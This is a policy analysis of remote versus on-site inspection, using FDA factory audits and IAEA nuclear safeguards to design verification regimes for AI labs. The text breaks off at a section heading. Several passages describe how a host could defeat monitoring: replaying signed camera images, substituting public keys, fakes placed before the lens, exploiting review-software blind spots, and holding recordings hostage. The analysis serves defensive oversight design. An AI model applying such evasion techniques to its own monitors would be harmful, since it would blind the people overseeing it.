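- Inspectors should consider a visit once circumstances permit, and may use the distant assessment as a reason to bring the next visit forward.
- Sites that no European or recognised partner inspector has ever visited should have priority for on-site inspection.
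- If a distant assessment of a new site finds a critical fault, the regulator should put the application on hold until someone can inspect in person.

A factory that passes a remote assessment gets a certificate that must state how the inspectors worked. Buyers can therefore see this information, which UKAS's rules allow management-system certificates to omit. EMA recommends that the site host and manage the video platform, with the inspectorate as a fallback. This is convenient when a factory cooperates, but under the same arrangement a hostile AI lab would control both the camera and the video feed.

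Regulators disagree about what to call the method and where it is feasible. ICMRA reports that some members accepted "remote inspection" in suitable cases, while others preferred "distant" or "remote assessment" because of the method's limits or their own laws. The European Union doesn't consider remote inspections feasible at the hospitals and clinics where researchers treat trial participants, but some authorities elsewhere had viewed identifiable patient records remotely.

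Regulators also differ in how willing they are to forgo visits. GAO asked seven foreign regulators how they oversee factories abroad. Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Switzerland and the United Kingdom said they used other regulators' inspection results in most of their decisions, partly because of limited staff and resources. EU member states and Japan relied more on their own foreign inspections. Two of the seven might accept a review of records in place of certain low-risk inspections. These choices seem to depend on money as well as on beliefs about what a remote check can show, so a regulator's heavy use of remote tools is weak evidence that it thinks they work well.

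### Why the video evaluations declined

Six of the seven regulators used interactive video during the pandemic, and all six cut back on it when travel resumed. GAO's interviews with FDA officials suggest why. A remote assessment meant to gather the same information as an inspection took about as much of an investigator's time, excluding travel, but did not allow a full assessment of the factory. Remote assessments also generally used the same investigators as inspections, and officials preferred to have them work on site when there was a choice.

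Staff in the United States also had to work in the middle of the night to inspect factories in Asia by video. They sometimes needed interpreters, and the connection was not always good. Because the factory controlled the video, investigators could not be certain they were seeing all of its operations. ICMRA found that remote inspections took more days than visits, although inspectors spent a similar amount of time inspecting.

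All ten current and former FDA investigators whom GAO interviewed preferred to inspect in person, except in limited circumstances such as an application from a factory with a good record. Ten people are too few to represent the whole workforce, and they may prefer visits because they are used to them. But FDA had found that travel was one of the main reasons its investigators were quitting. Their preference for visits carries more weight because it went against their personal interest in staying at home.

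### Visits without warning

FDA had usually told foreign factories that it was coming, up to 12 weeks ahead. Denigan-Macauley warned that this gave them time to fix problems before investigators arrived. In March 2022, as travel resumed, the agency started a pilot programme of unannounced in-person inspections in India and China. It defines "unannounced" as 72 hours' notice or less, and sometimes gives less than an hour. FDA compares these visits with ones that it announces at least eight weeks ahead.

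By May 2024, FDA had begun 114 pilot inspections in India, 94 of them unannounced, and 28 in China, 16 of them unannounced. It planned about 250 of each type across the two countries and expected the final evaluation to take several years. An internal review of the first phase in India found the practical problems manageable. Twice, investigators arrived to find another country's regulator already there. One factory had gone out of business, and staff at another, whose products FDA could already detain at the border, said it was not ready for inspection. These results show that unannounced inspections are feasible in India, but not whether they find more violations than announced ones.

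Inspections were harder to carry out in China, where GAO attributes delays partly to travel restrictions, a new visa process, and new laws on espionage and national security. FDA also decided to send two investigators on each unannounced visit, instead of the usual one, for safety. Governments that guard AI labs as strategic assets could similarly use visas and secrecy laws to delay inspectors, even if an agreement promises short-notice access.

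A video evaluation can hardly take a factory by surprise, because the two sides have to agree on a platform and should test it beforehand. EMA also suggests that inspectors might tell the site each evening which documents they plan to read the next day. This saves time, but it would also help a dishonest site prepare. Standing read-only access to an AI lab's systems would make surprise easier, because the inspectorate could log in on any day it chose.

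GAO describes a case in which being on site mattered. In December 2022, FDA began investigating an outbreak of drug-resistant infections from contaminated eye drops, which blinded some patients and killed others. When it inspected the factory, after patients had already been harmed, it found several faults, including that staff had not followed procedures for keeping microbes out. Reading the procedures would not have revealed this, and ICMRA's members had found video weakest for inspecting sterile work. A careful video tour might still have caught the fault, but nobody made that comparison.

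### Where remote evidence was enough

The best argument for remote methods is that FDA sometimes used them to check more factories than investigators could have visited quickly. In 2020, it saw a sharp increase in hand sanitisers that contained toxic substances such as methanol, so it sent manufacturers about 700 records requests to find out whether they were testing for contaminants as required. It sent about 170 more after contaminated liquid medicines were linked to more than 300 deaths, mostly of young children, outside the United States in 2022 and 2023.

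FDA used records requests like these to issue warning letters and to place manufacturers on import alert, which lets officials detain their products at the border. According to GAO, FDA acted because companies had failed to reply or had replied inadequately. The method therefore worked well against firms that could not produce a convincing record, but FDA can learn less from it about a firm that sends a complete and well-forged one.

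FDA had another advantage with the sanitisers: laboratory tests on the products had already revealed the contamination, so it did not need to trust the manufacturers' paperwork to know that something was wrong. An AI inspectorate could likewise run its own tests on a model that is on public sale and ask the AI lab to explain any surprising results. This would not help with a model that the lab only uses internally.

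Requesting records also saved FDA unnecessary trips. In fiscal years 2021 to 2023, it sent more than 500 requests to work out which factories it needed to inspect. In over 200 cases it found that no inspection was needed, for instance because the site was not making drugs for the US market. FDA also requested records from about 50 sites before planned inspections so that investigators could concentrate on areas of concern.

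The staffing benefits may matter most for a small inspectorate. In fiscal 2024, FDA's drug reviewers began to lead remote assessments for applications, which freed its field investigators for other inspections. Remote work could also help where few inspectors are willing to live. In June 2024, seven of the nine investigator posts in FDA's China office were vacant, and officials said staff worried about future lockdowns and arbitrary enforcement of security laws. Experts on AI training might be even less willing to take such a posting, because they have plenty of other job offers.

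Regulators are also trying *collaborative hybrid inspections*, in which one country's regulator goes to the factory while others join by video. Unlike the certifiers' blended audits, these involve several authorities sharing the same visit. By May 2024 FDA had taken part in two such pilot inspections, once on site and once remotely. For AI, a host that refused to admit a rival's officials might accept an inspector from a neutral country, with the rival's experts watching by video and asking questions. Those experts would have to trust the neutral inspector, but they would no longer have to rely on the lab's own employee to hold the camera.

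## How does the IAEA make data from an unattended camera trustworthy?

An inspectorate can do without the host's employee by installing its own camera and leaving it running, as the IAEA does at nuclear sites. States declare what nuclear material they hold and where, and the IAEA checks these declarations. Its main concern at a declared site is *diversion*, the removal of material for possible use in a weapon. Inspectors might count the used fuel in a reactor's storage pond in March and return in September. Without surveillance in between, they can't be sure they are seeing the same fuel, and they may have to measure it all again.

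Cameras and seals preserve continuity of knowledge in the months between inspectors' visits. Georgia Tech's *This travel case holds a toolkit containing equipment for inspecting nuclear facilities* describes this as a chain of verification that ends once someone breaks the seals or removes the cameras. Inspectors establish what an object is when they visit, and the camera only has to show that nobody has moved it since. Cameras also record long operations, such as refuelling a reactor, which the IAEA says can take weeks. Inspectors later check whether the work went as the host declared.

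### The size of the system

In 2025, the IAEA maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals, according to a video it showed at its safeguards symposium and cited in Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). An undated IAEA page also lists about 400 radiation detectors and other sensors.

Some sites send their data to the IAEA's headquarters in Vienna or to a regional office, a practice the agency calls *remote data transmission*. At others, the equipment stores its data until an inspector arrives. The IAEA monitored 140 facilities remotely in 2019 and, by its own count, 165 in 2023. In 2024 it checked more than 1,380 facilities and other locations in person. Only about one in eight of the places it checks therefore seems to transmit data remotely, although many of the rest may hold too little material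 to need a camera.

| | 2019 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance cameras | 1,425 | 1,376 | nearly 1,400 |
| Seals verified | 25,900 | 26,000 | more than 24,000 |
| Facilities monitored remotely | 140 | 165 | – |
| Verifications in the field | 2,953 | 3,136 | nearly 3,000 |
| Days in the field | 13,140 | 14,302 | – |

Between 2019 and 2023, the number of remotely monitored facilities rose by 18%, and the days that staff spent in the field rose by 9%. These totals provide no evidence that remote monitoring was replacing inspectors, though it may still have saved travel if the IAEA had more material to check in 2023. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) makes a more limited claim, that remote transmission spares inspectors from collecting data at the site and reveals early when equipment is deteriorating.

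### One image, from the sensor to the reviewer

The IAEA's main camera system is the Next Generation Surveillance System (NGSS). By mid-2025 the agency had almost finished replacing its ageing cameras with models based on the NGSS camera module. *The NGSS, an Overview and Discussion* (2012), a set of training slides from Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, describes the design.

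The camera takes up to one image per second, and an electronic seal can also trigger it when someone opens a container. The sensor sits inside a *tamper-indicating enclosure*, a housing that can't keep a determined intruder out but shows that someone has been inside. *Spent Fuel NDA Project* (Baldwin, 2014), a Sandia report on instruments for measuring used fuel, gives two examples. A powder-coated case will show an uneven patch if someone drills a hole and repairs it, and a small switch can send an alert when someone lifts the cover. The NGSS housing also destroys the camera's cryptographic keys if it detects tampering, so an intruder who opens the camera can't use it to sign false images.

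The camera signs each image inside this enclosure, close to the sensor. If a computer at the other end of a cable signed the images instead, someone could cut the cable and feed in other images. Baldwin adds that every signed message should contain something that changes over time, so that no two are identical. Otherwise a host could replay signed images from an uneventful week while it emptied the pond. *Authentication Approaches for Standoff Video Surveillance*, by Baldwin, Sickafoose and colleagues, compares this to the film *Ocean's Eleven*, in which thieves enter a casino vault while the guards watch a recording.

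After signing the image, the camera encrypts it, because anyone who intercepts a signed image can still read it. Encryption hides the image from everyone without the decryption key, possibly including the host.

The camera then saves the image on its own memory card. A second unit inside a tamper-indicating cabinet copies it to another card and a pair of mirrored drives. Both the camera and the cabinet have backup batteries. If the host cuts the power or the network connection, the camera can keep recording for a while, and the IAEA can collect the images later.

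At sites with remote transmission, the image travels to the IAEA over networks the agency does not control. Sandia's engineers assume that the host may interfere with its own network and that strangers may interfere on the internet, so the image has to be signed and encrypted before it leaves the camera.

Review software decrypts each image and checks its signature. Someone then has to look through the images for anything suspicious. At its top speed, one camera would take 86,400 images a day, most of them showing an unchanged room. Simple software can compare images pixel by pixel and flag any that differ. The IAEA is now introducing deep learning, in which software learns from examples to recognise objects of interest. By June 2025 it had authorised this at seven facilities in Canada and validated it for one in Japan. The IAEA reports that inspectors spend substantially less time on review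 as a result. Inspectors still judge what the images mean, but they may never see a movement that the software overlooks. A host that knew what the software tends to miss could try to exploit this.

### Why the private key stays in the device

Whether the camera's data can be trusted depends on who holds the signing key. *Key Management Strategies for Safeguards Authentication and Encryption* (Coram, Hymel and colleagues) explains the problem through four generations of a Sandia monitor. The monitor is an electronic seal that fastens a container with a loop of optical fibre. If someone opens the container, the loop breaks and the seal sends a message to the inspectorate.

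In the first generation, the device and the inspectorate's computer shared one secret key. Staff loaded the key into both by hand, so copies existed outside the device, where someone could steal them. To forge messages that the inspectorate would accept, a thief would need both the signing key and the encryption key. Each device also had two keys of its own, so a large site had many secrets to protect. But shared keys need less computing power, which matters for a device that has to run for years on a battery, and they allow simpler electronics, which a suspicious inspectorate can more easily examine for hidden features.

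Each second-generation device created its own pair of keys. It kept the private key inside and sent out only the public one, so a forger who stole the inspectorate's copy could not use it to sign fake data. If the device detected a break-in, it destroyed its private key and switched to a default key, which the inspectorate would recognise as a warning.

A private key is also preferable when one state may accuse another. If the camera and the inspectorate share a key, the inspectorate could have produced any signed image itself, and an accused government can say so. Baldwin notes that a shared key suits only a single recipient. If the camera signs with a private key, many recipients can check the data with the matching public key but cannot forge it, so a rival government or a neutral expert could confirm independently that an image came from the camera.

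The second generation was still vulnerable because the device sent its public key over the host's network when it first connected. A host could intercept that key, substitute its own and re-sign altered messages, and every signature would look valid. Encryption made this attack harder, but staff still loaded the encryption key by hand, and a thief might obtain it.

Coram and colleagues' solution was to have the inspectorate sign the device's public key before installation, perhaps at headquarters. The device sends the key through a secure channel to a machine that the inspectorate controls, and this machine signs it. When the device later connects from the site, it presents the signed key. The host can't replace the key because it can't forge the inspectorate's signature. NGSS cameras use a similar arrangement, in which the inspectorate certifies the key that each camera uses to sign images.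 So the remote link is trustworthy partly because someone at the inspectorate handled the device before the host did.

The fourth generation also creates new encryption keys whenever needed, instead of keeping one for the life of the device. The inspectorate can therefore give the host old data and the key to decrypt it, while keeping current data secret.

The delay prevents the host from adjusting its declaration to match the IAEA's measurements. Baldwin explains that the IAEA would insist on receiving the declaration before sharing those measurements. An AI inspectorate could likewise require a lab to declare its training runs before the lab sees the monitoring data.

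### Seals and state-of-health messages

A seal shows whether someone has opened a container, a door or the housing of the IAEA's own equipment. The older type is passive, so it can't send a signal and an inspector has to examine it. Its replacement, the Field Verifiable Passive Seal, lets inspectors do this at the site, so they send fewer seals back to headquarters. An electronic seal can keep a record or send an alert. A new electronic model, the Active Universal Asymmetric Seal, had reached eight facilities in four countries by mid-2025, and the IAEA had finalised the design of a wireless version.

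Sealing every container in a large store takes time, so the IAEA sometimes uses a laser curtain instead. The lasers detect anything that enters a defined area around the containers. By the end of 2024, five facilities had these systems.

Cameras also send *state-of-health messages*, which report whether they are working. Without these, inspectors in Vienna might not be able to tell a dead camera from a storage room where nothing is happening. If a camera should report every hour and misses three reports, the inspectorate knows that its record has a gap and when the gap began. This helps with completeness, the property that seemed hardest to show for an AI lab's records. The missed reports don't explain the gap, which could be due to a faulty cable or a host that wanted to avoid observation.

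Baldwin recommends leaving radiation instruments on between measurements for a similar reason. Their ordinary background readings give the inspectorate some assurance that nobody has interfered with them. If the background is too weak to be useful, the system can include a known source of radiation so that the instrument always has something to detect. An AI inspectorate might similarly submit small test jobs to a monitored computer cluster at unexpected times and check that they appear in the log.

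The IAEA reports that its cameras, seals and other monitoring systems were available more than 99.9% of the time in the year to June 2025. It calculates this by comparing the number of failures with the number of times it used a system. The figure is good evidence that the equipment is reliable, but it only measures breakdowns, so a camera would count as working even if someone had faked what it recorded without being caught.

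### What a signature cannot show

A signature can prove what reached the sensor, but not that the scene was genuine. If someone places a photograph of the storage room in front of the camera, the camera will sign and encrypt the image of the photograph as normal. Baldwin and colleagues call this "before the lens" tampering. Installing several cameras within view of each other helps partly, because anyone who approaches one appears on another. A clock in the room helps very little, because its owner can set it to any time.

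One proposed remedy is to shine light into the scene in a pattern the host can't predict. The inspectorate's equipment might project a blue spot on the left of one image and two red spots on the right of the next. It records the settings with each image, and software checks that the image shows the expected pattern. A photograph or an old recording would show the wrong one. The light doesn't need to be obvious to the eye as long as the software can detect it.

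The researchers were working on a camera system for highly radioactive rooms. Mirrors at the end of a long pipe would relay the picture to a camera behind a shield wall. This layout would protect the electronics but give an intruder more places to insert a false image. The researchers built a simplified version on a laboratory bench, with an IAEA-type camera about two metres from the mirrors, a toolbox as the scene, and lights of four colours. The camera could see the scene through the mirrors, and a blue spot projected onto the toolbox was clearly visible to the naked eye in a brightly lit room.

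This was an early test of the optics. Software did not yet detect the spots automatically, the lights were not synchronised with the camera, and no one tried to deceive the system. A well-equipped host might put a screen in front of the lens, detect each flash and add a matching spot to its fake picture. Whether it could do so quickly enough would depend on the timing and complexity of the pattern, which the bench test did not explore. Still, the principle is useful beyond cameras. The inspectorate introduces an unpredictable change and checks that the response could only have come from the real object at that moment.

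The IAEA has also looked for ways to protect equipment that can't sign its own data, such as analogue cameras in areas of high radiation. *Use of Specialized Security Techniques to Enhance the Authenticity of Surveillance Data* (Simlinger, Rocchi and Hadfi, 2014) describes two. The first is a chip that monitors a cable for changes that might indicate tampering. The second uses the slight pattern of noise that each image sensor leaves in its pictures, which can identify the camera. Preliminary tests of the noise method on NGSS images were promising, but neither technique would detect a photograph held in front of the genuine camera.

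Baldwin shows that the gap can be even wider for instruments that measure used fuel under water. The detector is in the pond, and a cable carries its signals to electronics at the side. If only the electronics are inside a tamper-indicating enclosure, a host could disconnect the detector and attach a device that generates convincing signals, and the false data would still be digitally signed. Even if the detector were perfectly protected, the inspectorate would need other instruments to establish which fuel assembly it was measuring, whether the assembly was in the right position, and whether something nearby was affecting the reading.

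Baldwin also found that none of the instruments he reviewed was ready to work unattended. They had worked well with an expert present who could see what was in the detector, but they needed much more engineering to run alone. AI safety tests may need a similar amount of extra work, because someone who receives only the signed score doesn't know which model was tested, as a researcher running the test would.

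### What people still do on site

The IAEA's remote equipment reduces some visits to collecting information that a machine can't, but it also creates work of its own.

- Technicians install cameras, sensors and seals, and return for scheduled maintenance and repairs.
- Inspectors examine tamper-indicating enclosures by eye. A remote alert covers only the kinds of break-in that the equipment can detect, and a carefully repaired hole may not be one of them.
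- They check passive seals, and replace seals when someone has to open a container for legitimate work.
- They compare the building with the design that the state declared, which the IAEA calls *design information verification*. It has done this repeatedly at the used-fuel repository in Finland and at a fuel factory under construction in Japan. Cameras that cover every door on the plan would miss material leaving through a door that isn't on it.
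- They measure material and take samples for laboratories. The IAEA collected nearly 1,000 samples in 2025, including environmental ones that might reveal undeclared work.

A floating robot can now help staff check used fuel in storage ponds, so they spend less time near radiation, but they still bring the robot to the pond.

The IAEA says its monitoring systems have played a vital role in maintaining continuity of knowledge in Ukraine, where the war has restricted inspectors' access to some facilities. This depended on earlier visits, when inspectors installed the equipment. An inspectorate that had never entered an AI lab would start with less confidence, because it would have no trusted equipment inside and no floor plan it had checked.

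### Why nuclear material suits this method

Nuclear fuel is unusually easy to monitor because each fuel assembly is a heavy object with a definite location. If a storage pond held 300 assemblies in March and reliable cameras show that none was removed by September, it still holds 300. Used fuel needs shielding and lifting equipment to move, so inspectors can concentrate their cameras on a few routes. It also emits radiation, so they can use detectors as well as cameras.

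Other nuclear material is harder to account for because factories process it as powder, liquid or gas, which can't be counted like fuel assemblies. The IAEA has to weigh it, analyse samples and use statistics to judge whether the amounts add up. Small losses could go undetected because they fall within the measurement error. Camera footage of a vessel can't show whether it contains exactly the amount of uranium listed on its label.

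The IAEA can also allow some delay in detecting a diversion. It estimates how long a state would need to obtain weapons-usable material by each possible route, and groups the routes by whether they take up to two years, two to five years, or longer. It checks the shorter routes and the more sensitive material more often. If a route takes a year, discovering after a month that an assembly is missing still leaves time to respond.

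Cameras at declared sites can't detect secret sites. To find those, the IAEA needs other sources, such as environmental samples, inspectors' access to additional locations, and satellite images. It bought more than 2,800 satellite images in 2025.

Like fuel assemblies, an AI lab's chips are physical objects, so inspectors can count them, seal the cabinets that hold them, or watch a loading bay. But someone can copy a model's weights without moving or changing the original, so neither a camera nor a hash of the original would reveal the copying. Training and testing also happen while the chips stay in place. A camera could help show that 10,000 chips remained in a hall for a month, but the pictures would look the same whichever model the lab had trained on them.

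## Did remote monitoring let nuclear inspectors stay at home during the pandemic?

Remote monitoring mostly did not let inspectors stay at home. When COVID-19 closed borders in March 2020, the IAEA was already receiving data from cameras, seals and radiation detectors in about 30 states, and this equipment kept running. But the IAEA (2021) reported to its Board of Governors that it still made 1,680 inspections between March and November 2020. It also checked building designs 526 times and made 131 *complementary accesses*, which are visits outside the routine inspections, such as to look for undeclared nuclear work.

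Over the whole of 2020, the IAEA's field activities fell by only about 3%, from 2,953 to 2,856, while the FDA's foreign inspections fell by 94% between fiscal 2019 and fiscal 2021. Days in the field also fell by about 3%, to 12,767, but the IAEA includes travel and rest in that figure. Journeys took longer in 2020, so the time inspectors spent at nuclear sites may have fallen by more.

### A slow spring and a busy autumn

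The IAEA's safeguards work slowed during the pandemic, though its Director General, Rafael Grossi, said that it "did not stop for a single minute". *Safeguards implementation during the COVID-19 Pandemic*, the IAEA's June 2020 report to the Board, gave inspection totals for the first three months, and later reports extended the count. Subtracting each total from the next gives the pace of inspections.

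| 2020 | Inspections | Inspections per month | Design checks | Complementary accesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March to May | 274 | 91 | 29 | 16 |
| June and July | 483 | 242 | 208 | 28 |
| August to November | 923 | 231 | 289 | 87 |

The first count may be slightly low because the IAEA issued it only four days after the period ended. The IAEA also warns against comparing these part-year figures with the same months of 2019, since it plans visits by the year. But it is fairly clear that the IAEA made the most urgent visits in the spring, put off others, and caught up once travel became easier.

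The IAEA told its Board that it had carried out all of its "most time-critical" field work. That wording would allow for some slightly less urgent work to have slipped. In the slides *Implementation of IAEA safeguards during the COVID-19 pandemic*, Derrough (2021), an IAEA section head, makes the weaker claim that the agency did most of the time-critical activities.

In 2021, the IAEA completed visits postponed from 2020 and spent more than 14,600 days in the field, well above the 2019 level, according to Porter's *Safeguards during COVID-19*, an article in the agency's own magazine. It was still making more than 3,000 field verifications a year in 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. So the IAEA doesn't seem to have concluded from the pandemic that it could visit less.

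### What it cost to keep travelling

With many commercial flights cancelled, the IAEA chartered aircraft for the first time. Belgium, France, Germany, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Commission contributed €3.93 million for the flights, including €1.78 million for travel to Iran. By early 2021 the flights had carried about 200 inspectors and technicians to inspections in ten states. If those trips used all the money, they cost nearly €20,000 a person. The IAEA could afford this, since €3.93 million was less than 3% of its €145 million regular safeguards budget.

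Between March and November, IAEA inspectors spent 1,884 days in quarantine outside Austria, where the agency is based. That is equivalent to seven inspectors isolating for the whole nine months. Some isolated for up to 14 days before they could start work, and quarantine rules often stopped them from visiting several states on one trip. Others drove across several borders or left Vienna without knowing how they would get home.

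The IAEA had 875 safeguards staff, so it could absorb these losses. An AI inspectorate of 20 would have lost a third of its inspectors.

The difficulty of visiting in person also depended on how cooperative the host was. Some states waived quarantine for inspectors who tested negative, or cleared their flights through closed airspace. The IAEA's inspectors for Iran spent no time in quarantine there. A host that wanted to delay a visit could have applied the same health rules strictly and cited public health as a credible reason.

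### Inspectors who already lived nearby

Canada and Japan account for about 24% of the IAEA's inspections, and the agency has regional offices in Toronto and Tokyo. Staff based there avoided some of the problems of travelling from Vienna. The offices helped carry out 71 of the 274 inspections between March and May, and 130 by the end of November. They also supported nine equipment maintenance and repair jobs.

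These offices made the IAEA less dependent on open borders, but their staff still had to enter the facilities. The staff also faced local lockdowns and worked from home for a time. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had a similar advantage because it stations resident inspectors at nuclear power plants. In 2020 these inspectors worked partly from home, with remote access to plant data. But they already knew their plants and had the authority of a domestic regulator, so their experience is a poor guide to what a foreign inspectorate could do from abroad.

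For AI, a small office near a major lab would be useful if flights stopped or visas slowed down. The host country would still have to let the office's staff enter the country and the lab.

### How remote data bridged the delays

The IAEA described its extra remote monitoring as a compensatory measure, meant to maintain continuity of knowledge and reduce the effect of delayed visits. If inspectors were due back at a storage pond in April but could not come until July, cameras could help them rely on their last count for longer, but could not replace it.

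The IAEA had little chance to expand remote monitoring quickly, because technicians normally have to install the equipment. It monitored 140 facilities remotely in 2019 and 142 in 2020. According to *Nuclear Verification*, a chapter of the IAEA's annual report for 2020, the agency had cameras at 260 facilities at the end of that year. At least 118 of these therefore sent no data remotely, and someone had to go there to collect the images.

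Remote monitoring was especially useful at the damaged Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, where inspectors can't reach the nuclear material in three of the reactors. The IAEA installed cameras and radiation monitors, which send data to its Tokyo office, so that nobody could remove the material without its knowledge. But inspectors continued to check what they could reach, visiting the site at short notice, and the IAEA re-verified fuel as workers moved it out of a storage pond.

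The IAEA had to gather some of its evidence on site. In 2020 it collected 489 samples of nuclear material and 460 environmental samples for laboratories to analyse.

Inspectors also have to compare remote data with what the host declares, and many more states than usual sent their reports late. According to the IAEA, one state said local restrictions had prevented it from providing its declarations at all. If an AI lab's declaration of its training runs arrived three months late, the inspectorate might have a complete power record but no declaration to compare it with during that time.

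### Analysts could not always work from home either

Most IAEA staff in Vienna worked from home between mid-March and the end of June 2020. But they had to write their evaluations of states on a secure computer system that they could use only at the agency's offices. Staff also had to be at headquarters to check returned seals and to test equipment for contamination. The IAEA let a limited number of people into the building and accepted slower work to protect confidential information. Its laboratory near Vienna stopped processing new samples of nuclear material for about two months.

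An AI inspectorate would probably face similar restrictions, because labs would be reluctant to share details of their training methods if analysts could open them on a laptop at home. With remote monitoring, inspectors could avoid flying to the lab but still have to travel to a secure room every day.

### The loss of surprise

The IAEA called short-notice and unannounced inspections its "most significant challenge" of 2020. In some states it normally carries out routine inspections with little or no warning, which discourages the state from diverting material or misusing a facility between scheduled visits. Pandemic restrictions prevented some of these inspections.

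*Impact Of Covid-19 Restrictions On Implementation Of Random And Unannounced Safeguards Activities* (Whitlock, Renis and colleagues, 2021), a paper by IAEA staff, explains that the agency could not keep its access unpredictable. When an inspector had to quarantine for 14 days before visiting a plant, the host had two weeks' notice. A charter flight or a request for an entry permit could also alert the host.

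The IAEA could still inspect with little warning once its staff were in a country. Complementary access can take place within 24 hours, and sometimes with only two hours' notice, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on safeguards activities in 2019*. The IAEA reported more of these visits than in 2019. It was presumably comparing the same months of each year, since its total for all of 2019 was 149. An inspector who had already completed quarantine for a scheduled visit could perhaps ask to see another building that afternoon.

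Whitlock and colleagues describe a common framework for assessing each missed or affected inspection and recommending what to do instead. The IAEA then drew up a separate set of additional or substitute measures for each state concerned. These may have worked well, but its reports to the Board give no details, so outsiders can't judge how much deterrence the measures restored.

Remote monitoring preserves one kind of surprise, because the host doesn't know which images a reviewer will examine closely and gets no warning before an always-on camera records something. But the host knows where the camera is, whereas an unannounced inspector might look in a room without one or ask an employee an unexpected question.

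### Maintenance that could not be done remotely

The remote monitoring equipment still depended on people who could travel. By the end of May 2020, the IAEA was rescheduling 22 trips to install or maintain equipment and another 21 to provide technical and scientific support for inspections. Facilities had suspended routine work or deferred anything they considered non-essential, and the agency expected a backlog when they reopened.

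This delay does not seem to have caused serious failures. In August the IAEA reported that all its remote monitoring equipment had operated normally. Its cameras, electronic seals and other systems were available more than 99% of the time in the year to June 2020. The IAEA attributed this to preventive maintenance and to designs with spare and replaceable parts, so a system could keep working if one component failed.

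These results are good evidence that well-maintained equipment can go several months with fewer visits, but they don't show that it could go several years. The number of data streams fell from more than 1,700 in the spring to 1,611 at the end of the year. Some equipment may have been waiting for repair, or a facility may have closed or changed its set-up.

Technicians resumed travelling, and by the end of November they had made at least 34 trips to maintain, install or support equipment. Supporting equipment in the field took about 1,700 calendar days, including more than 340 in quarantine. The IAEA also sent about 210 shipments of equipment.

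An AI agreement that relied on sealed power meters or cameras would need to plan for this. If only the inspectorate's technicians may open a device, a broken one can't be repaired until they arrive, but letting the host's staff repair it means trusting them with the equipment that monitors them. Installing two devices where one would do is probably the simplest way to reduce the problem, though both will eventually need maintenance.

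### Did the law keep inspectors travelling?

Arguably, the IAEA kept travelling because its agreements required it to, and the technology could have let many more inspectors stay at home. The agency certainly took its legal duties seriously. Before the pandemic, Aparo, then head of its safeguards department, wrote in *Meeting the challenge of nuclear verification* that it was "legally obliged to verify" agreements with 183 states. In June 2020 the agency cited its obligations under those agreements as a reason for keeping critical operations going. It also had to remind officials in a few states that they had no right to suspend its access unilaterally.

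But the agreements let the IAEA adjust its timetable of visits. Under the terms of each agreement, the agency decides how often and how intensively to check a state, taking into account the state's nuclear facilities and the type of material it holds. Its annual plan for each state lists the activities needed to meet technical objectives, and it can change the plan if a visit is impossible. In 2020 it postponed some visits and found substitutes for others. It still chartered aircraft for visits it considered urgent, which suggests that it did not think its remote data was enough for them.

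The IAEA's legal and technical reasons to keep travelling are hard to separate, because its legal duty is to provide credible assurance and its technical judgement determines what counts as credible. It may also have had an institutional reason. If it had accepted being denied access during the pandemic, a state might later have cited that as a precedent for keeping inspectors out.

Almost all of this evidence comes from the IAEA, which had an interest in showing that its visits mattered and that it had coped. It reached conclusions for every state where it applied safeguards in 2020, even though it had missed some short-notice inspections. The substitutes may have been good enough. Or those inspections may matter mainly because they deter cheating, in which case missing some of them for a single year might not show in the IAEA's findings.

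## What becomes of remote monitoring when the host does not cooperate?

During the pandemic, most states still helped IAEA inspectors get in. Iran has instead withdrawn cooperation in stages since February 2021, usually after a political dispute. The IAEA first lost access to some of its recordings, then lost some of its cameras, and finally lost access to the most important sites.

### Recordings that stayed in Iran

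Iran had accepted two layers of monitoring. Its safeguards agreement, which the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) requires, lets the IAEA check its nuclear material. In a 2015 deal with major powers, Iran also accepted limits on its nuclear programme and extra monitoring in return for sanctions relief. The extra monitoring covered workshops that make parts for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. The United States left the deal in 2018 and reimposed sanctions, and Iran began to drop its commitments.

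On 23 February 2021, Iran stopped applying the extra measures but left the equipment on. A temporary arrangement, described in the IAEA's *Iran Turns off Twenty-Seven Cameras* (2022), let the agency keep its cameras running and service them every three months, while the recordings stayed in Iran under seal. The IAEA would see them only if Iran returned to the deal. IranWire reported that Iran threatened to erase the recordings if the United States had not lifted sanctions within three months. Iran doesn't seem to have erased them, because the IAEA was still referring to the stored data in June 2022.

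This was better than turning the cameras off, because the IAEA might later have used the recordings to reconstruct what had happened. But the agency couldn't react to events as they occurred, and Iran controlled the place where the recordings were kept.

A government might offer an AI inspectorate the same compromise for a lab's logs. The inspectorate could ask for a daily hash of the stored data to detect any later substitution. A hash can't restore a deleted file, though, so it would be safer to send an encrypted copy abroad and leave the decryption key with a neutral party.

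### The missing storage device

In June 2021, an apparent sabotage attack, which Iran blamed on Israel, hit a centrifuge-parts workshop at Karaj. It destroyed one of the IAEA's four cameras there. Iran removed all four and showed them to the agency, but the destroyed camera's storage device was missing. According to Business Recorder, Grossi doubted that the footage had simply vanished and called its disappearance "very strange".

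Iran and the IAEA reached a deal on monitoring cameras in September 2021. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, had warned that it had recently become significantly less confident in its continuity of knowledge, according to UN News' *IAEA strikes deal with Iran on monitoring of nuclear programme* (2021). But two months later, Iran had still not let inspectors reinstall cameras at Karaj, according to IAEA reports described by Israel Hayom (2021). The two sides settled the matter in December, on terms that let Iranian security and judicial officials first examine a sample camera in front of the agency's inspectors, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021).

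By then, the Karaj workshop had gone about six months without working IAEA cameras. Grossi thought it was a "logical conclusion" that advanced centrifuges recently installed at another site had come from Karaj, but the IAEA could not verify whether the workshop had restarted.

The attack may have destroyed the storage device, or someone may have taken it. Digital signatures on the images are no help if the images are gone. If the camera had sent each image abroad immediately, the IAEA would at least have had the footage up to the attack.

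### The removal of 27 cameras

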